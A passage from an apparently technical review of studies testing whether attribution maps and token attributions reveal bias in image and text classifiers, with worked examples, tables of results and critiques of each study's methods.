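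The first classifier correctly labelled 81.0% of male doctors but only 62.8% of female doctors, and 77.5% of female nurses but only 57.0% of male nurses, an average gap of 19.4 points. But on test photographs with the same imbalance as the training data, it was slightly more accurate than the balanced classifier (79.3% against 77.8%), so an ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed the problem.

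Tong and Kagal then examined 200 Grad-CAM maps for each classifier, 50 for each combination of occupation and sex. A map counted as biased if it highlighted the face, the head, the hair or headwear typical of one sex, such as a hijab. Surgical caps did not count, because both sexes wear them. A map that highlighted several things counted as unbiased only if the highlighted region did not overlap significantly with any of the listed features.

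| Men among the doctors in training | Accuracy gap between the sexes | Biased-looking maps, out of 200 | Difference in error rates among those maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 19.4 points | 38 (19%) | 59.6 points |
| 75% | 3.7 | 40 (20%) | 15.7 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 32 (16%) | 10.8 |
| 25% | 9.2 | 36 (18%) | 17.6 |
| 0% | 25.9 | 38 (19%) | 39.3 |

The accuracy gap was almost ten times as large for the first classifier as for the balanced one, but 19% of the first classifier's maps looked biased, compared with 16% of the balanced one's. That difference of six maps is too small to rule out chance. (The paper gives the balanced classifier's gap as 2.0 points, but the accuracies it reports for the four subgroups imply 4.0.) A researcher could have found three highlighted faces for a figure among the maps from any of the five classifiers.

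A rough calculation suggests that the count is about right for the first classifier, at 19%, but several times too high for the balanced one, at 16%. If a classifier decides a share $r$ of the photographs by sex alone and is equally accurate for both sexes on the rest, its accuracy gap is $r$, so the gap estimates that share. The excess may not come from Grad-CAM, because the coding rule treats every highlighted face as a sign of bias, even though faces also carry information that has little to do with sex, such as a surgical mask or glasses.

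The last column of the table follows the accuracy gap much better. For the first classifier, seven of the eight biased-looking maps of female doctors came from wrong predictions, compared with three of the ten for male doctors. But this measure requires each person's sex and true occupation, and an auditor who has those can calculate the accuracy gap directly. It is also based on only about ten maps per subgroup. Tong and Kagal found that reading a map takes about as much work as labelling a photograph with the person's sex.

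Maps might still save work for an auditor who wants to check several attributes at once. To test this, the researchers trained a classifier of basketball and volleyball players in which sex and jersey colour were equally unbalanced. Most of the maps highlighted the jersey and shorts. Jersey colour did cause the larger disparity, but the maps showed little of the effect of sex, so a strong bias can mask a weaker one.

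Tong and Kagal compared Grad-CAM with TCAV, which estimates how often a concept chosen by the user, such as "man", pushes a model towards a class. The difference between the TCAV scores for "man" and "woman" was 6.5 points for the balanced classifier and at least 32.5 for the other four. TCAV therefore detected that those four were biased, but not by how much. The difference was 37.5 points for the classifier with an accuracy gap of 3.7 points, and 34.5 for the one with a gap of 25.9. Tong (2020) concludes in his thesis on the same experiments, *Detecting bias in image classification using model explanations*, that explanations help to detect bias in most scenarios but are noisy and estimate its degree poorly.

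### A tag, a stripe and a blur

Tong and Kagal knew they were looking for effects of sex. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations also reveal a bias that the auditor does not expect. They imagined an engineer who receives a model for detecting knee arthritis and does not know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the X-rays.

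The researchers trained networks to estimate bone age from X-rays of hands, to grade arthritis from X-rays of knees and to recognise breeds of dog. They added a signal to the training images of one class only. It was a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background. To measure how strongly a network relied on the signal, they took images that it did not assign to that class, added the signal and counted how many it now did. For a network $f$ and a class $j$, this spurious score is

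$$\Pr\bigl[f(x \text{ with the signal}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\bigr].$$

Networks that scored above 0.85 counted as faulty. Networks that scored below 0.1 for every signal and every class counted as normal.

Adebayo and colleagues tested the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and Guided Backpropagation. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image, and Guided Backpropagation discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network. Three measures compare pairs of maps by structural similarity, which is 1 for identical maps. The researchers treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The ranges below cover all three tasks, with those for Guided Backpropagation in brackets.

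| Measure | Maps compared | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal (high is good) | Faulty network's map of an image with the signal, and an ideal map that highlights only the signal | 0.47–0.79 (0.76–0.88) | 0.13–0.31 (0.13–0.35) |
| Unknown signal (high is bad) | Faulty and normal networks' maps of an image without the signal | 0.32–0.42 (0.64–0.75) | 0.22–0.38 (0.64–0.71) |
| False alarm (high is bad) | Faulty and normal networks' maps of an image with the signal | 0.45–0.68 (0.68–0.73) | 0.33–0.56 (0.51–0.73) |

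An auditor who suspected the tag and inspected images that contained it would generally have seen the methods highlight it. The results for the stripes were similar. All the methods failed on the blur, even though the researchers knew where it was.

A highlighted tag was also poor evidence that a network relied on it. Adebayo and colleagues took maps from normal networks, which ignored the tag, and compared them with the ideal map for a faulty network that relied on it. For the plain gradient on the dog pictures, the normal networks' maps had a similarity of 0.76 to this ideal, compared with 0.71 for the faulty networks' maps. Guided Backpropagation had the best scores for known tags but also the most false alarms.

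The scores for unknown signals are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods cannot reliably reveal a signal that the auditor does not know about. But for three of the four methods, the faulty and normal networks' maps were only weakly similar, and low similarity is supposed to indicate a fault. A comparison between two normal networks trained from different random starting points is missing. If their maps also had a similarity of about 0.4, the low similarity between faulty and normal networks would not be evidence of a fault. Even a real difference would not tell the auditor what was wrong, and the auditor of a deployed model seldom has a normal network to compare it with.

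### Whether people reject a faulty model

Adebayo and colleagues therefore also tested 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions, with or without explanations, and rated how likely they were to recommend it for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told one group that the classifier might rely on spurious signals and told the other, blinded group nothing. The median ratings were:

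| Explanation | Normal model, blinded | Normal model, warned | Faulty model, blinded | Faulty model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The blinded participants did not conclusively reject the faulty models with any method. The maps did make them less confident in these models. Those who saw maps gave a median rating of 3, compared with 4 from those who saw only predictions, and the paper marks this result as statistically significant. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and an organisation could easily deploy a model that its reviewers feel neutral about.

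Among participants who saw maps, a warning did not lower the rating any further. Only the warned group with TCAV gave the faulty models a median rating below 3. TCAV can give a score for the planted signal by name if someone has thought to test that concept, whereas people viewing a map must notice the signal and work out that it matters. People who saw influential training images gave every model a 3, which suggests general doubt rather than an ability to tell the models apart.

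### A classifier that reads the maps

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the similarity measures were at fault. In a toy task, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure for known signals, where a perfect explanation scores 1.

Their alternative replaces the human reader with a classifier. For each planted signal, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They made maps with Integrated Gradients and trained a classifier on those from 70 networks of each kind to tell the two kinds apart. The Explainer Divergence Score is this classifier's accuracy on maps from the remaining 60 networks. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and the noise heatmaps scored 0.51.

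The images were computer-drawn shapes, and the signals were a small square in one corner, a vertical stripe and random noise over the whole picture. On flat shapes, the scores were 0.80 for the square, 0.83 for the stripe and 0.72 for the noise. On three-dimensional shapes, all three were at least 0.98. The classifier could identify the faulty networks even from maps of images that contained no signal and belonged to a class that had never been linked with one. It did so 59% to 69% of the time for flat shapes and at least 98% for three-dimensional ones. People could see nothing unusual in these maps.

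These scores show that attribution maps can contain information about a bias that human readers miss, but not that an auditor could find an unknown bias this way. The classifier learned from 70 networks that relied on the same signal it later had to detect, and an auditor who could build such networks would already know what to look for. Cardozo and colleagues would have to train the classifier on some signals and test it on others to show that it detects unknown ones. Maps of simple shapes may also be much easier to tell apart than maps of photographs. The reply is a good objection to the similarity scores, but it does not refute the result of the user study.

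### Synthetic brains

In *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence for medical imaging*, Stanley, Souza and colleagues (2024) controlled everything in the images, including the bias. They generated 2,002 three-dimensional brain scans by deforming a template of an average brain, giving each synthetic person a different overall brain shape. About half of the brains also had a local deformation in the left insular cortex to represent a disease.

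The bias was another local deformation, unrelated to the disease. The researchers added it to 70% of the diseased brains and 30% of the healthy ones, so that a network could use it as a shortcut. They made three versions of the dataset with the same synthetic people: one without the bias deformation, one with it next to the disease region, and one with it in the opposite hemisphere. Any difference between networks trained on these versions must come from the planted deformation.

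Stanley and colleagues trained a convolutional network on each version from five random starting points. They also tried three remedies. Reweighing gives more weight to rare combinations, such as healthy brains with the bias deformation. Unlearning trains the network until it can no longer predict who has the deformation. The third trains separate networks for people with and without it. The table shows how much the planted deformation widened the gap in true positive rate (sensitivity) between brains with and without it.

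| Training | Deformation near the disease region | Deformation far from it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.1 points | 17.4 points |
| Unlearning | 12.2 | 4.6 |
| Reweighing | 0.4 | −0.8 |
| Separate networks | −2.3 | −3.1 |

To see whether the maps reflected these changes, the researchers averaged SmoothGrad maps of 10 correctly classified images from each group and calculated how bright the bias region was relative to the whole map. The region was clearly brighter after ordinary training than in networks trained on the version without the deformation. Its brightness returned to about that unbiased level after reweighing and with separate networks, but stayed higher after unlearning, in line with the remaining gaps.

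Attribution maps did better here than in the experiment with doctors and nurses. The scores distinguished a remedy that worked from one that only partly worked, even though unlearning had left the network no better than chance at predicting group membership. *Investigating the Relationship Between Debiasing and Artifact Removal using Saliency Maps* (Sztukiewicz, Stępka and colleagues) likewise found that successful debiasing moves saliency away from regions linked to protected attributes. But 10 images are a small sample, and, as with the retinal photographs, they exclude missed diagnoses.

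The separate networks also show that a large disparity can exist even when the map is clean. With the deformation near the disease region, they detected 92.7% of diseased brains in the group with the deformation and 72.1% in the other group, a gap of almost 21 points. The gap arose because one network had seen mostly diseased brains and the other mostly healthy ones. The planted deformation was not the cause, since separate networks trained on the unbiased version had a gap of 23 points. The maps correctly showed that the networks no longer relied on the bias region, but an auditor would have been wrong to conclude from this that the networks worked equally well for both groups.

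### Tests on newer networks

The networks that classified doctors and nurses, X-rays, dog breeds and synthetic brains were all convolutional, and Stanley and colleagues left vision transformers for later work. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and exchanges information between all of them, so the content of one patch can more easily affect how the network processes another.

Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, turned the comparison with an unbiased model into a test called OSCAR. It uses three networks: the one under audit, one trained for the same task on balanced data, and one trained to predict the protected attribute. The method divides each image into regions, ranks them by attribution and takes each region's median rank over the test set. Let $e_T$ and $e_S$ be what is left of the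 ranks of the audited network and the attribute network after a linear regression removes whatever the balanced network's ranks explain. The result is the partial correlation

$$\rho = \mathrm{corr}(e_T, e_S).$$

A high value means that the audited network departs from the balanced one by giving more attribution to the regions that reveal the attribute.

The researchers planted a link between sex and hair colour in photographs of faces, and between sex and fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. When only 0.5% of the training images went against the link, the correlation was 0.96 for faces and 0.91 for X-rays with ResNet50, a common convolutional network. As they raised this share to 40%, accuracy improved for the group with the lowest accuracy, while the correlation fell below zero for faces and towards zero for X-rays. This fall is better evidence than the high starting correlations, because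 neighbouring regions of a smooth map have similar ranks, which makes high correlations more likely by chance.

OSCAR therefore responded to the degree of bias, which Tong and Kagal's counts did not. It also distinguished networks that used information about sex from those that merely contained it. A simple classifier could predict sex from the internal features of the face networks almost equally well whether their training data were biased (0.982) or balanced (0.972), on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Achara and colleagues report similar results for a vision transformer in an additional check.

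In a later, larger test, *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) planted biases in five datasets and trained both ResNet50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. They applied the same three-way comparison to individual images, using a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, and then grouped images with similar patterns. In the face images, the shortcut maps concentrated on the lower part of the picture, while the maps of the proper evidence concentrated on the hair. In the X-rays, the shortcut appeared around the shadow of the breast and below the lungs.

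To check the maps, the researchers masked the eighth of each image with the strongest shortcut evidence. If those regions had carried the bias, the gap between the best-served and worst-served subgroups should have narrowed. These are the results for ViT-B/16, in percentage points:

| Planted link | Gap, biased network | Gap, balanced network | Change after masking shortcut regions | Change after random masking |
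|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour and sex (faces) | 24 | 7 | +4.4 | +8.8 |
| Fluid around the lungs and sex (X-rays) | 37 | 10 | −7.3 | +23.2 |
| Type of bird and background | 42 | 6 | +0.9 | +12.3 |
| Tumour and hospital (tissue samples) | 32 | 11 | +7.9 | +4.3 |
| Melanoma and image source (skin) | 38 | 14 | −3.7 | −1.5 |

The gap narrowed in only two of the five datasets. Masking the shortcut regions did less harm than random masking in four, but this comparison favours the maps, because the shortcut masks avoided the regions most useful for the task and the random masks did not. The maps did worst where the bias had no fixed location, as when a hospital's tissue samples differ in staining or scanner, which affects the whole image. Damping the shortcut regions inside the transformer while amplifying the task regions narrowed the gap in all five datasets, by 3.1 to 12.8 points, though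 this does not show how much the shortcut maps contributed.

### Why the results differ

The experiments used different kinds of signal and gave their readers different amounts of help:

| Experiment | Reader knew the signal | Form of the signal | Unbiased comparison | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and Kagal | Yes | Visible, on the face and head | Balanced classifier | Counts barely differed |
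| Adebayo and colleagues, tag | Yes | Visible, in one place | Normal network | Detected, with false alarms |
| Adebayo and colleagues, blur | Yes | Hard to see, across the background | Normal network | Missed |
| Adebayo and colleagues, blinded users | No | Planted in dog pictures | None shown | No conclusive rejection |
| Cardozo and colleagues | Learned from examples | Square, stripe or noise | 100 normal networks | Detected by a classifier |
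| Stanley and colleagues | Yes | One brain region | Same brains without the bias | Scores followed the remedies |

Fairness auditors are better placed than the blinded users because they usually know which protected attribute they are worried about, but they may not know which proxy carries the information. Someone who checks a hiring model for reliance on sex will probably look at faces and hair but may not think of the background colour. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) proposes a way to search for unnamed cues in ViT-B/16. It looks for concepts that the network relies on for a class but that seldom appear with that class in an unbiased set of images. The method produced candidates for the classes "freight car" and "hummingbird", but nobody had planted these cues, so we can't tell from these examples how many others it missed.

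Even an auditor who knows the planted signal may look at the wrong images. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network learned to recognise sheep by a patch added to the training images, and it often misclassified sheep without the patch as cows. A Grad-CAM map of one of these errors could not highlight the patch, because the patch was not in the image. In fairness audits, a bias often harms people who lack a favoured feature, and their images may contain nothing for a map to highlight.

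Saliency maps can highlight the location of a fixed-position signal even in images that lack the signal. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, describes a network that learned to associate a white square in one corner with cars. The brightest point of its Grad-CAM map fell in that corner for all the test images with the square and for 92% of those without it. For gradient saliency maps, the figures were 96% and 56%. An unbiased network's maps rarely peaked there. The biased network had presumably learned to use the corner's contents, so an empty corner also counted as evidence. An auditor who saw the same empty corner highlighted in many images would have reason to investigate, but would not yet know why the network relied on it.

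A heatmap can only show where something is, and blur, changes in lighting and a scanner's characteristic noise have no obvious location. The same may be true of signals of race that are spread across an X-ray. Averaging heatmaps by position also fails when a visible cue appears in different places in different images. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) instead adds up attribution by the type of object or region it falls on, and this method found planted shortcuts that appeared in only a small fraction of the images.

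How strongly the models relied on the planted signal probably explains some of the differences too. In the experiments with the tag, adding the signal changed at least 85% of the eligible predictions to the planted class. In the rough model of the doctors and nurses, sex alone decided about 19% of the first classifier's cases. A biased hiring or medical model may well be closer to the doctor and nurse example, since a model that based most of its decisions on one irrelevant feature would often fail ordinary tests.

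The meaning of a highlighted region also depends on what else it contains. The deformation in the synthetic brains carried no information except group membership, so any extra brightness there was a sign of bias, whereas a face can be highlighted for other reasons. An unbiased comparison model helps because it shows how often a region is highlighted for those other reasons. Without the balanced classifier, the 19% would have looked like a measurement of bias, although most of it had other causes.

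Such a comparison model is hard to build in practice, because training one on balanced data requires group labels and enough examples of rare combinations. In their face experiments, Achara and colleagues had only 1,374 training photographs of blond men, compared with 2,500 for each of the other three groups.

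## Token attributions tested against measured bias in text classifiers

Counterfactual swaps are easier to make in text than in photographs, so researchers can measure how much a text classifier's prediction depends on gender without planting a bias in the classifier. Wang and colleagues used such swaps to test 16 variants of attribution methods on hate-speech detection. They asked whether attribution scores can be used to identify biased predictions, choose the fairest of several models, and reduce bias during training.

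### From one comment to a correlation

The test data were online comments that mention a race (Black or white), a gender (female or male) or a religion (Christian, Muslim or Jewish). Wang and colleagues left out comments that insult a group by name, because an insult is a legitimate reason to call a comment toxic. They trained BERT and the related model RoBERTa to classify the comments. They also asked three general-purpose language models, including Qwen3-4B, whether each comment was toxic.

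Suppose a classifier reads "She told the women in the office to shut up" and gives these probabilities that the comment is toxic:

| Version of the comment | Probability of "toxic" |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 |
| "She" hidden | 0.66 |
| "women" hidden | 0.52 |
| "shut" hidden | 0.30 |
| "He told the men in the office to shut up" | 0.58 |

Occlusion gives "She" a score of 0.04, "women" 0.18 and "shut" 0.40. The reliance score for the comment is therefore 0.18, the larger of the two scores for identity words. "Shut" scores higher but doesn't count because it signals no group. The counterfactual swap in the last row gives an individual unfairness of $0.70 - 0.58 = 0.12$.

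Wang and colleagues computed both numbers for every comment and correlated them separately for each combination of group and predicted label, such as comments about women that the classifier labeled toxic. They then averaged the absolute values of the correlations. A high average means that comments with higher reliance scores also tend to have predictions that change more when the group changes.

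### Which scores flag biased predictions

For the comments about race in one of the two datasets, Civil Comments, the average correlations were:

| Attribution method | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, absolute value | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Occlusion, signed | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Attention weights | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Integrated Gradients, L2 norm | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients, mean | 0.45 | 0.04 |
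| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Gradient × input, L2 norm | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Gradient × input, mean | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| KernelSHAP (a sampling version of SHAP) | 0.21 | 0.02 |

Occlusion did best on BERT, and gradient scores combined by the L2 norm did best on Qwen3-4B. Their correlations were statistically significant in all, or all but one, of the combinations of group and label. Wang and colleagues found similar patterns on the second dataset, on the other models and in a smaller test on tweet sentiment.

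The size of the effect differs a lot between the two models. Reliance accounts for about 44% of the variation in unfairness at a correlation of 0.66, but only about 10% at 0.32. Because the averages use absolute values, random scores would average about 0.025 rather than zero, given 4,000 comments in four categories of similar size. KernelSHAP therefore did no better than chance on Qwen3-4B.

Occlusion succeeds partly because it works much like the swap. Occlusion hides an identity word, the swap replaces it, and both measure how the output changes. The same result would be more surprising for a method that never alters the text.

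When a swap works, an auditor may have little reason to predict its result instead of performing it. Both approaches need a list of identity words, and for race the swap takes only one extra run of the model. Reliance scores are more useful where a swap doesn't work. For example, "hijab" has no obvious Christian counterpart, and swapping the groups in a comment about the history of slavery makes it false. The list used for reliance scores also need not be complete. When Wang and colleagues scored reliance on gender with five pronouns but measured unfairness with 222 words for each gender, the correlations barely changed.

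### Why magnitudes do better than signed averages

A language model represents each word as a list of numbers (768 in BERT), and gradient methods give each number its own score. To get one score per word, an analyst can take the mean or the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of squares. If the scores for a word are 0.6, −0.5, 0.4 and −0.5, their mean is 0 and their L2 norm is about 1. The mean makes the word look as if it has no influence, although the output is sensitive to all of its numbers.

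The L2 norm of the gradient also has a direct connection to the swap. Replacing an identity word changes its list of numbers from $e_g$ to $e_{g'}$. If the change is small enough for a linear approximation, the output changes by

$$\bigl|f(x^{(g')}) - f(x)\bigr| \approx \bigl|\nabla_e f \cdot (e_{g'} - e_g)\bigr| \le \|\nabla_e f\|_2\,\|e_{g'} - e_g\|_2 .$$

A small norm therefore guarantees a small effect, as far as the approximation holds. A small mean guarantees nothing.

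Signs can cause trouble even when a method gives each word a single score. Individual unfairness is an absolute value, so it is high whether the identity word raises the probability of the predicted label or lowers it. Consider four comments about women that a classifier calls toxic:

| Comment | Signed reliance | Individual unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
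| 4 | −0.15 | 0.11 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.00. Without the minus sign in the last row, it is 0.99.

Wang and colleagues say the mean-based scores did poorly because they depend on getting the direction of each word's contribution right. The occlusion results suggest that cancellation within a word matters more. Signed occlusion scores did almost as well as absolute ones, probably because an identity word usually pushes the prediction in the same direction across texts with the same group and predicted label. The large losses came from averaging over the numbers that represent a word, which lets positive and negative values cancel.

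### Choosing the fairest model

A company with several candidate models might want to deploy the one with the lowest average reliance on identity words. Wang and colleagues tested this way of choosing a model with seven versions of each BERT-type classifier, one ordinary and six trained to reduce bias, and four ways of prompting each language model. They computed average reliance on a validation set of 200 to 500 comments, ranked the candidates by it, and compared the ranking with average individual unfairness on the test set.

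No attribution method consistently matched the simpler approach of measuring unfairness with swaps on the validation set. For the language models, this direct measurement ranked all four candidates correctly. That is a less demanding test than it sounds, because four candidates have only 24 possible orders. The direct measurement was also better at identifying the fairest candidate. Wang and colleagues advise against choosing models by their attributions, especially since attributions often take longer to compute than swaps. Occlusion, for example, took 4.2 seconds per comment on Qwen3-4B.

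Reliance scores can flag biased predictions within a model and still fail to rank models by fairness, because the relation between score and unfairness can differ from one model to another. Suppose model A's reliance scores are always twice its individual unfairness, and model B's are always half. Within each model, the correlation is perfect. But if average unfairness is 2 points for A and 4 for B, their average reliance scores are 4 and 2, and an auditor who relies on the scores picks B even though A is fairer. Wang and colleagues suggest that training against bias changes how a model responds to its inputs, which makes its scores hard to compare with those of the original model.

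They also tried to predict group disparity, using the difference in average reliance between groups to predict gaps in accuracy, and the same difference among toxic or non-toxic predictions to predict gaps in false positive and false negative rates. The resulting rankings were no better than chance. But neither were rankings based on the gaps measured on the validation set, so attribution may not be the reason they failed. If a validation set had 250 non-toxic comments about each group and the false positive rate were 10%, the gap would have a standard error of 2.7 points. For race, five of the seven BERT versions had a test-set gap smaller than that, so a validation set of this size would hardly have been large enough to rank them.

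### Penalising reliance during training

Developers can also add the attribution scores of identity words to the quantity that training minimises:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha L_{\text{debias}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{task}}$ measures classification errors, $L_{\text{debias}}$ is the average attribution to identity words, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Wang and colleagues tried five values of $\alpha$ for each method and kept the one with the best balance of accuracy and fairness on the validation set. They repeated this for each measure of bias, so the results for different measures can come from different models.

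The penalty consistently reduced the disparity in false negative rates for race, gender and religion, usually with little loss of accuracy. Effects on the other measures were mixed. These are the results for race in BERT with Integrated Gradients, in percentage points:

| Training | Accuracy gap | False positive gap | False negative gap | Average individual unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.63 | 1.04 | 8.85 | 3.64 |
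| Penalty on mean-type scores | 3.34 | 3.34 | 2.14 | 2.98 |
| Penalty on L2-norm scores | 3.42 | 3.67 | 3.42 | 2.90 |

The repeated values 3.34 and 3.42 appear in the paper's own table and may be copying errors. The gap in false negatives fell by more than half and the model became less sensitive to the identity words, but the gaps in accuracy and false positives grew. Training on comments with the identity words swapped had a similar drawback.

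Combining the two approaches brought individual unfairness close to zero. With swapped training comments and a penalty on gradient × input, it fell to 0.001 points for race, compared with 0.55 for the swapped comments alone and 1.47 for the penalty alone. The results for these combinations do not include accuracy, which matters because a classifier that gave every comment the same probability would have zero individual unfairness.

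Attribution scores may no longer be a good way to audit a model once a developer has trained it to keep those scores low. Wang and colleagues tested this by repeating their first test on the BERT models with reduced racial bias. Occlusion and most L2-norm scores still flagged biased predictions about as well as before. Attention weights did much worse, particularly in models whose training had penalised attention to identity words, and Integrated Gradients lost accuracy after gradient-based penalties. An auditor should therefore use a different kind of method from the one used in training.

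### Fidelity does not identify the best method

Auditors cannot simply choose the method that scores highest on standard tests of fidelity. DecompX, which traces each word's contribution through the network's layers, had the best comprehensiveness score for BERT (16.08), but its correlation with unfairness was only 0.40. Attention weights scored 4.50 on comprehensiveness and had a correlation of 0.62. Occlusion with absolute values had the highest correlation, 0.66, despite having one of the lowest comprehensiveness scores, 0.79.

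Wang and colleagues give two reasons for the mismatch. First, fidelity tests depend on the scores of all the words in a comment, while a bias audit needs only the scores of the identity words. Second, the tests mask words, while the swap replaces identity words with words for another group.

They conclude that a method's fidelity has no clear link to its ability to detect bias. Their figures support this better for BERT than for Qwen3-4B. If we rank the 15 methods tested on each model by comprehensiveness and then by correlation with unfairness, the correlation between the two rankings is −0.04 for BERT but 0.56 for Qwen3-4B. Fidelity may therefore be a useful guide for some models, but an auditor can't assume so in advance.

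### Whether people can use the maps

The tests described so far use only one identity word's score from each map, but a human auditor sees the whole map. Wang and colleagues ran a study with six annotators and 48 comments about race, half classified by BERT and half by Qwen3-4B. The annotators read each comment and judged whether it was toxic. They then saw three attribution maps of the model's prediction, either all with signs or all without. They rated each map from 1 to 5 on how easy it was to interpret and how much the prediction seemed to rely on racial bias.

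| Map | Correlation of bias ratings with individual unfairness | Average rating for ease of interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, absolute value | 0.43 | 2.92 |
| Attention weights | 0.40 | 2.26 |
| Occlusion, signed | 0.34 | 2.78 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.25 | 2.52 |
| Gradient × input, L2 norm | 0.12 | 3.18 |
| Gradient × input, mean | −0.08 | 2.44 |

The maps that people found easiest to interpret were among the least useful for finding bias. Four of the six annotators said that unsigned maps helped them more and were less noisy.

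With 48 comments, a correlation of 0.43 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.17 to 0.64, so the study can't reliably rank the better methods. It also had no condition in which annotators rated bias without a map. Annotators may already suspect that race played a part after seeing only the comment and the prediction, and the study doesn't show how much the maps added.

### Language models as judges of bias

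Asking a language model whether a prediction was biased would be cheaper than asking people. Wang and colleagues tested this approach on Qwen3-4B's predictions for 4,000 comments about race, with Qwen3-4B itself and the larger GPT-OSS-120B as judges. In one version, they asked the judge whether stereotypes had influenced the prediction. In another, they asked it to list the five words that had influenced the prediction most, and counted the prediction as biased if the list included an identity word. For comparison, they flagged the half of the predictions with the highest gradient scores, using the L2 norm.

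| Method | Predictions flagged | Average unfairness if flagged | Average unfairness if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, direct question | 86 | 0.065 points | 2.59 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B, direct question | 399 | 4.42 | 2.35 |
| Qwen3-4B, five words | 2,063 | 3.55 | 1.49 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, five words | 2,153 | 3.33 | 1.65 |
| Gradient score, top half | 2,000 | 5.02 | 0.09 |

When Qwen3-4B judged its own answers directly, the predictions it flagged as biased were much less sensitive to race than the rest. GPT-OSS-120B did better, but the 2,000 predictions with the highest gradient scores were still more unfair on average than the 399 it flagged. Both judges are open models from 2025, and stronger models may give better answers. But the gradient is computed from the classifier itself, while a judge that sees only the comment and the prediction has to infer how the classifier works.

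The figure of 0.09 for the bottom half is strikingly low, and the identity words may not be the whole reason. When a model is almost certain of its answer, changing any single word hardly moves the probability. For a probability $p$ computed from an underlying score $s$ by the usual logistic formula, the slope is

$$\frac{dp}{ds} = p(1 - p),$$

which is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but only 0.01 at $p = 0.99$. If the gradient scores were computed on probabilities, they would be low for confident predictions whichever word the auditor examined. Ranking the comments by $p(1 - p)$ alone would show how much of the separation comes from the model's confidence.

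### Agreement with human rationales

Some researchers compare attributions with the words people consider important, instead of with a swap. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert, 2026) uses HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 social media posts in which annotators marked the words that justified their labels. The researchers scored how highly an attribution method ranked the marked words in each post, with 1 for a perfect ranking, then averaged the scores for each of eight groups that the posts target.

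With Integrated Gradients on BERT, agreement was highest for posts about women (0.58) and lowest for posts about refugees (0.47), a gap of 0.11. (The paper's summary gives 0.08, which doesn't match its scores for the groups.) RoBERTa's gap was about 0.06. Talukdar and colleagues then trained RoBERTa to predict the marked words as well as the labels, and to remove information about the target group from its internal representation. The gap fell to 0.03. Most of the reduction came from removing group information, which alone lowered the gap to 0.036, while predicting the marked words alone lowered it to 0.052.

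A gap in agreement between groups is hard to interpret as bias. If a model calls a post hateful because it contains the word "refugee", an accurate attribution method will highlight that word, and agreement will be low if the annotators marked an insult instead. The low score would then reflect a fault in the model. Low agreement could also result from a poor attribution method, or from annotators who worked differently on posts about different groups. Even a random ranking scores roughly the share of words that annotators marked, so a group whose posts have 40% of their words marked would score higher by chance than one with 30%.

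Talukdar and colleagues argue that fair predictions and equally plausible explanations are separate goals. Their evidence is that RoBERTa classified posts better than BERT but still had a gap in agreement. That comparison concerns accuracy, and error rates for each group would be needed to assess whether the predictions are fair.

### Words that push a model towards a stereotype

The other words in a sentence can also express a stereotype. Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2025), in *Bias Attribution in Filipino Language Models*, studied these words using 204 pairs of Filipino sentences about gender and sexual orientation. In one pair, Mr. Reyes always reprimands his female helper in one sentence and his male helper in the other. A model counts as biased if it assigns a higher probability to the more stereotypical sentence in well over half of the pairs.

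To score a word $u$ that both sentences share, such as "reprimands", the researchers hide it and record the probabilities that the model gives to every possible word in its place. They compare these with $G_u$, a distribution that gives the actual word a probability of 1:

$$b(u) = \sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}(P_{u,\text{more}} \,\|\, G_u)} - \sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}(P_{u,\text{less}} \,\|\, G_u)}.$$

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and "more" and "less" refer to the more and less stereotypical sentences. Since $G_u$ puts everything on one word, the divergence depends only on the probability $p$ that the model gives to that word:

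$$\mathrm{JSD} = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[p\log_2 p - (1 + p)\log_2(1 + p)\bigr].$$

If the model gives "reprimands" a probability of 0.30 in the sentence about the female helper and 0.20 in the other, the score is $0.70 - 0.78 = -0.08$. A negative score means the word pushes the model towards the stereotypical sentence. For a RoBERTa model trained on Filipino text, the words for "reprimand", "always" and "helper" all had negative scores in this pair.

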